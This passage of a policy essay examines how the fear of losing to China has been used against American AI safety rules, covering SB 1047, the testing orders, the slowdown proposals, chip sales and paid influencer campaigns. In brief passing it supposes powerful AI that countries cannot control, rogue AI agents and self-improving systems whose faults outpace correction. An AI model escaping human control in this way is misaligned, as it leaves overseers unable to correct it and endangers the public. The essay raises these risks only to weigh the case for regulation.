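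Europe's experience is a limited guide to how a mandate would affect the United States, which already has the capital and computing power that Europe lacks. It suggests that light rules would not drive the American industry away. But Europe fell behind over decades and never led in frontier models, so its history can't show whether the United States would keep its lead after a two-month delay.

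## How the China argument has been used against regulation

Since 2024, American politicians and executives have used the fear of losing to China to argue against several AI measures. Most of these measures would have reduced developers' lead little or not at all, and one was voluntary. The argument is stronger against the slowdown proposals of autumn 2026, which could shorten that lead by months. People have also cited the same fear to support opposite policies, including both tighter and looser limits on selling chips to China.

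### SB 1047 and the Biden order

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have made developers liable if their models caused "severe harm", for example by helping someone release a biological weapon. It would also have required developers to undergo yearly outside audits and be able to shut a model down completely. In an open letter, AI entrepreneurs and researchers called the bill "catastrophic" for innovation and warned that it would let "places like China take the lead", according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in the Taipei Times. OpenAI also opposed the bill, but argued that Congress should make such laws.

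Governor Newsom vetoed the bill the next month. His main stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, so the veto does not show that the China argument was the reason for it.

Scott Alexander roughly estimates that outside audits would add at most about 1 percent to training costs, which is far too little to hand China the lead. Liability is harder to budget for, because one successful lawsuit over a mass-casualty attack could cost a company billions. That risk would have been greatest for American developers that publish their models' weights, because they can't control what people do with a downloaded model. Chinese developers are strongest in open models, so the letter's warning was plausible for those, but much less so for the closed models that account for the American lead.

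The argument was next used against President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. A week later David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that R1 proved Trump right to revoke it. Sacks argued that the order had hamstrung American companies with no regard for whether China would restrict its own, and said China obviously would not.

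The order mainly required frontier developers to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. Even by an industry estimate, the quarterly reports proposed under the order would have cost each company less than $1 million a year. That could not have hamstrung OpenAI, which released o1 while the order was in force. China was also regulating its own developers more heavily by then. Sacks was right only in the narrower sense that the Chinese rules did not cover catastrophic risk.

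### Speeches, submissions and testimony in 2025

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and warned that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces. The next month, companies sent the White House suggestions for its national AI plan. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google's claim that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government.

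In May 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race" that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be disastrous for the American lead. Two years earlier he had asked the Senate for an agency that would license such models.

Altman's later view isn't wrong just because he changed his mind, and a licence without a deadline could hold up a model for months. But neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act, both then before state legislators, required approval, so he was attacking a much more burdensome measure than the ones that later became law.

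### Attempts to block state laws

The most ambitious use of the China argument was an attempt to stop American states from regulating AI. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

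The White House published a plan for national AI legislation on 20 March 2026. House Speaker Mike Johnson and other Republican leaders promised to work on it so that America could "beat China in the global AI race" (Salcedo, 2026, *Johnson Says GOP to Work With Democrats to Implement AI Policy*). In a speech four days later, Johnson promised to "regulate only where we must" (Speaker Johnson's office, 2026). Democrats opposed the plan, but Michael Kratsios of the White House still hoped for a bipartisan bill that year, Semafor reported. California's AI safety law, SB 53, remained in force at the end of 2026.

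Supporters of a single national law have a reasonable argument about cost. A company that sells in every state could have to pay lawyers to check 50 sets of definitions and deadlines. This has so far been a small problem for frontier safety laws, because the state laws are so similar. The argument is stronger for laws on everyday uses of AI, such as Colorado's, which bind many ordinary businesses. The moratorium would have blocked both kinds of law, so its supporters could point to the cost of laws on everyday uses while also removing frontier safety laws.

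### The testing order of 2026

On 21 May 2026, Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI testing while the executives he had invited were already on their way to Washington. "We're leading China," he told reporters, adding that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. Kahn (2026) explains in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that the order would have let companies volunteer their most advanced models for testing by national security agencies up to 90 days before release. The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had prompted the plan, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported it.

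Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, called Trump that day to object. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies both develop advanced models, made similar calls. According to Politico, Sacks feared that voluntary testing would work like a licence in practice and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

These fears had some basis. The week before, Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, had suggested that the administration would license AI models much as the government approves drugs. But the White House chief of staff publicly rebuked him. Chinese registration also shows that a formal filing can work like a licence.

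However, the administration was already controlling one American model more tightly than the order would have. Kahn reports that the White House had stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, and describes this as a kind of ad hoc licensing. In June the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. Companies might have found it easier to plan around a written procedure with a fixed time limit.

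Trump's decision also divided his supporters. Steve Bannon, a former adviser, and more than 60 other Trump loyalists had just asked him to have powerful models tested and approved before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to safety-test models before release. The institute campaigns against extinction risks from AI, so its choice of questions may have favored its side, but the majority is large. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was privately alarmed at the slow progress on AI policy.

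Trump signed a narrower order on 2 June that reduced the testing period to 30 days. The cut let a company that volunteered for testing and waited the full period release its model two months sooner, but it preserved hardly any of the true American lead over Chinese developers. Sheehan expects opponents to use the China argument again if anyone tries to strengthen the order.

### Responses to the slowdown proposals

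In an essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in frontier AI development. Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him, though less than four months earlier Musk had lobbied against voluntary testing, a much smaller measure.

When a reporter asked Trump the next day whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that the government could add guardrails but did not name any, and he blamed "negative forces" for the warnings (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also suggested that winning would help with the risks.

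Speaker Johnson opposed a moratorium, arguing that China would overtake America. He told CNN that if Congress rushed into regulating AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China" (Duster (2026), in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). But he also wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" and proposed a meeting with the industry's leaders. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries wanted immediate action to slow development, but neither man proposed specific rules.

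Johnson's warning about a moratorium is sound if Chinese developers carry on at full speed, since five months without any American research would use up the whole lead. But Amodei had proposed slowing down only as far as the lead allowed. Johnson's other warning, about hurried regulation, is too broad, because a law requiring developers to publish a safety plan would not make the United States lose the race, even if Congress passed it quickly.

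Sacks told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He admitted he had not seen what they saw in their labs. He also suspected them of selfish motives, since a company whose model enabled a damaging cyberattack could face enormous lawsuits.

Bessent made a similar argument. In June he said that America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead (Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In an October interview with Axios, he again said that America could not lose its lead to the Chinese. But when the interviewer asked about executives who wanted regulation, he answered, "Well, then they should slow down" (Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

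Using competition with China to argue against compulsory delays but not voluntary ones seems inconsistent at first, because both can last equally long. The best defence is that the American lead depends only on the best American model. If Anthropic slows down voluntarily and OpenAI stays equally far ahead of Chinese developers, the US keeps its lead, whereas a mandate would slow both companies. That defence fails if all the leading companies slow down, and the heads of several of them had just said they wanted to.

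In mid-September, Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described Congress as divided and inactive, and significant safety legislation as unlikely before a major incident. The White House published its voluntary accord two weeks later. The accord set no waiting period, so the administration kept its full lead but did not gain the extra time for safety work that Amodei wanted.

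### Different policies from the same fear

Officials and executives at a Washington conference in September 2025 agreed that America had to beat China but disagreed about chip sales and safety rules, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, said the country needed a "metric for winning". Without an agreed metric, people can use the same goal to justify very different policies.

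| Policy | How it might keep America ahead | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer safety rules | American developers move faster | The rules cause real delay, and Chinese developers don't slow down as much |
| Tighter chip controls | Chinese developers have less compute | China can't soon replace the missing chips |
| More chip sales | China stays dependent on American chips | Dependence holds China back more than the extra compute helps it |
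| Safety rules and an agreement | America can be careful without falling behind | China also slows down, and each side can check the other |

Bessent has used America's lead over China as a reason both to negotiate and to avoid regulation. In May 2026 he said it was "of utmost importance" to stay ahead of China, and that the American lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Goldstein and Salib argue the reverse, that a smaller lead makes an agreement more attractive. Both could be partly right, because the country behind has more to gain from a deal and the country in front has less reason to offer one.

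Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Scoop* that Bessent said in September he was open to talks with China on "shared risks", even though the administration had flatly rejected calls to slow down. Bessent then discussed rogue AI agents and AI-aided terrorism with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. By October the United States was planning to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents. But Trump said at about the same time that he did not want an AI safety deal with China.

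An incident warning system would take away almost none of the American lead because it would not require any developer to slow down, so the fear of losing to China is a poor reason to oppose it. Bessent himself complains that Chinese models are "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones but lack guardrails, which is a good reason to want a warning system.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, wants America and China to slow down together. He argues that America acting alone would "risk running the same race with China", and he thinks cooperation should be easy. China's response so far suggests it would not be, since its foreign ministry pushed back that same week against American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering".

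### The charge of inconsistency on chips

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* accuses some of the loudest opponents of safety rules of also favouring Nvidia's chip sales to China. Alexander's main example is Sacks, and he cites a New York Times report that Sacks questioned Washington's consensus against selling AI chips abroad. Speakers at the Hill and Valley Forum, a meeting of lawmakers and technology executives in March 2026, were united against China but disagreed about whether American companies should keep their best technology at home. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia had just received approval from the American and Chinese governments to sell advanced chips to China.

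The charge is serious if the aim is to protect the American lead. Alexander relies on an Institute for Progress projection that large direct chip sales to China would cut the American compute advantage from between ten and 30 times to about two. On his scale, a fall from tenfold to twofold would shorten the lead by about eight to 17 months, compared with three to six days for the safety bills.

Nvidia later won approval to sell the H200, an older chip than the one in the projection, so the real loss should be smaller. But even a tenth of the projected loss would be about eight times the loss from the safety bills.

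Supporters of the sales reply that America also has to win the world market for chips. When the administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025, Sacks argued that it made no sense to hand Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, the whole Chinese market when Nvidia could compete for it with a less capable product. On this view, every chip Nvidia sells in China deprives Huawei of money and experience.

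Someone who measures success by the worldwide share of American products can oppose safety rules and favour chip sales without contradiction. The inconsistency arises when someone opposes a safety rule because it would shorten the American lead by months, but defends a chip sale because it would increase market share. Anyone who holds both positions should explain why the market share matters more than the lost months, which requires estimating how much the sales would delay Huawei. Alexander expects no delay, because he thinks China's government is determined not to depend on foreign suppliers and would keep developing its own chips while using American ones.

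Some also defend the sales by arguing that a shortage of compute forces Chinese developers to become more efficient. Alexander replies that extremely strict safety rules would also leave American companies with less compute, yet nobody expects those rules to strengthen them. This is a good answer to people who think scarcity helps only Chinese developers. He also claims that Chinese models are no more efficient than American ones, but this is harder to reconcile with how little training compute Kimi K2 Thinking seems to have needed.

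Some people argue that America should keep its lead modest, because a very large one would frighten China into making chips its top priority. Alexander points out that they can't consistently object that a safety rule might shrink the lead.

The charge fits some individuals better than the administration as a whole. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted the chips that Chinese companies can rent abroad, while the White House continued to reject a slowdown in AI development. These positions are consistent because both protect the American lead over China.

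### Paid messages and private interests

Wealthy backers have also paid to promote the industry's views. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reports that Build American AI, a new offshoot of the super PAC Leading the Future, prepared a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign in October 2025 for federal instead of state regulation. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Build American AI does not have to name its donors. It has said that it holds $50 million in cash, according to Ecarma's *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (2026). That is twice what Alexander allowed for a year of safety testing at one company.

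In November 2026, Model Republic's investigation *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that companies or groups had probably paid more than 80 influencers on X to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Some articles defended chip sales to China, and others attacked "AI doomers" or called Anthropic and OpenAI "woke". Only three of the articles took a cautious or pro-safety view of AI.

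The investigator, Philip Dowdell, followed the shortened links in the posts. Many of them passed through an intermediate web address that recorded the influencer and the campaign before opening an article. Some then opened pages whose addresses named Urban Legend, a marketing company, as the source of the visit. In a 2023 copy of Urban Legend's web software, Dowdell found the company's contract terms, which promised to pay influencers when people responded to their links. He identified at least two dozen AI campaigns this way.

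This is good evidence that Urban Legend organised the campaigns, but much weaker evidence about who paid for them. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, which Dowdell connects to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to Sacks. But an influencer could promote those articles without being paid by the group, and an article that helps Nvidia could come from someone else who favours the sales.

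Urban Legend declined to comment, and three websites whose articles featured in the campaigns did not respond. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a group that campaigns to hold AI companies to account, so it has its own point of view. Radauskas (2026), in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, covered the findings a day later and described the influencers' role as alleged.

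Hidden payments can mislead people about how many others independently hold a view, but they don't make the view false. Selling H200 chips to China would have the same effect on the lead whether an influencer praised the sales for money or out of conviction. The same applies to the calls from Musk and Zuckerberg, who both had a commercial reason to oppose testing. Their companies' interests don't change the effect a 90-day test would have.

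A speaker's motive matters more when outsiders can't check the claim. Alexander's 1 percent estimate of compliance costs came from people who work at AI companies, and the public has to take the companies' word for much of what their unreleased models can do. Sacks is right that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown partly to avoid lawsuits. But if they fear being sued over a cyberattack, that suggests they think such an attack is possible.

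### Abiri's critique and the best reply

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the argument against safety law the "Regulation Sacrifice". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* he defines it as the view that each month gained by moving faster adds more to national security than oversight could add by reducing risk. He accepts for the sake of argument that countries are racing and asks whether deregulation makes them more secure.

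Abiri answers by dividing the dangers into three periods, following Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony. In the near term, deregulation makes cyberattacks and automated propaganda easier. Later, it spreads the ability to make biological weapons, which only a few state laboratories once had. In the long term, it encourages countries to deploy very powerful AI that they can't control. Each country drops its safeguards because it fears the other will, and both end up in more danger.

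Abiri's argument is persuasive about the dangers from a country's own models. If America stopped testing in order to stay ahead and then released a model that helped terrorists, it would have developed AI faster but made itself less secure. The argument is weaker for foreign models, because an American testing law would not stop an attacker from downloading a Chinese model's weights.

Some of Abiri's evidence is also weak. He says that investment flows towards regulated markets, but European companies made about a quarter fewer venture deals than expected after the EU's privacy law took effect. He argues that leads don't last because the gap between Chinese and American models fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Such percentages are a poor measure of a lead, although he is right that followers catch up fairly quickly. He also says the Regulation Sacrifice persists because it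 serves powerful interests, which may explain why people repeat the argument but doesn't show whether it is wrong.

The best case against regulation combines points from several of its opponents. If Chinese models are nearly as capable as American ones and have weaker safeguards, as Bessent says, a law that moved customers or technical leadership to China would make the world less safe. Small regulatory duties also create offices and procedures that later governments can use to impose larger ones, as Sacks feared, so it makes sense to object early. And if AI begins to improve itself, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can catch up.

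The first point is right in principle, but so far there is no evidence that a law has moved customers or leadership to China. The record on the second point is mixed. Opposition has made some measures smaller, including California's law and Trump's order, but California's governor has since backed proposals that would go well beyond SB 53.

Alexander adds that a testing law could save the industry from much stricter rules later by making an AI disaster less likely. Governments tend to overreact after a disaster, as they did with aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

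The third point is the hardest for Abiri to answer, because his claim that leads disappear quickly assumes that followers can keep catching up as they have until now. They might not be able to if AI improved itself quickly enough. But people would also have less time to notice and correct a dangerous fault in such a system, so skipping tests to gain a month's lead would be most dangerous when that lead is most valuable.
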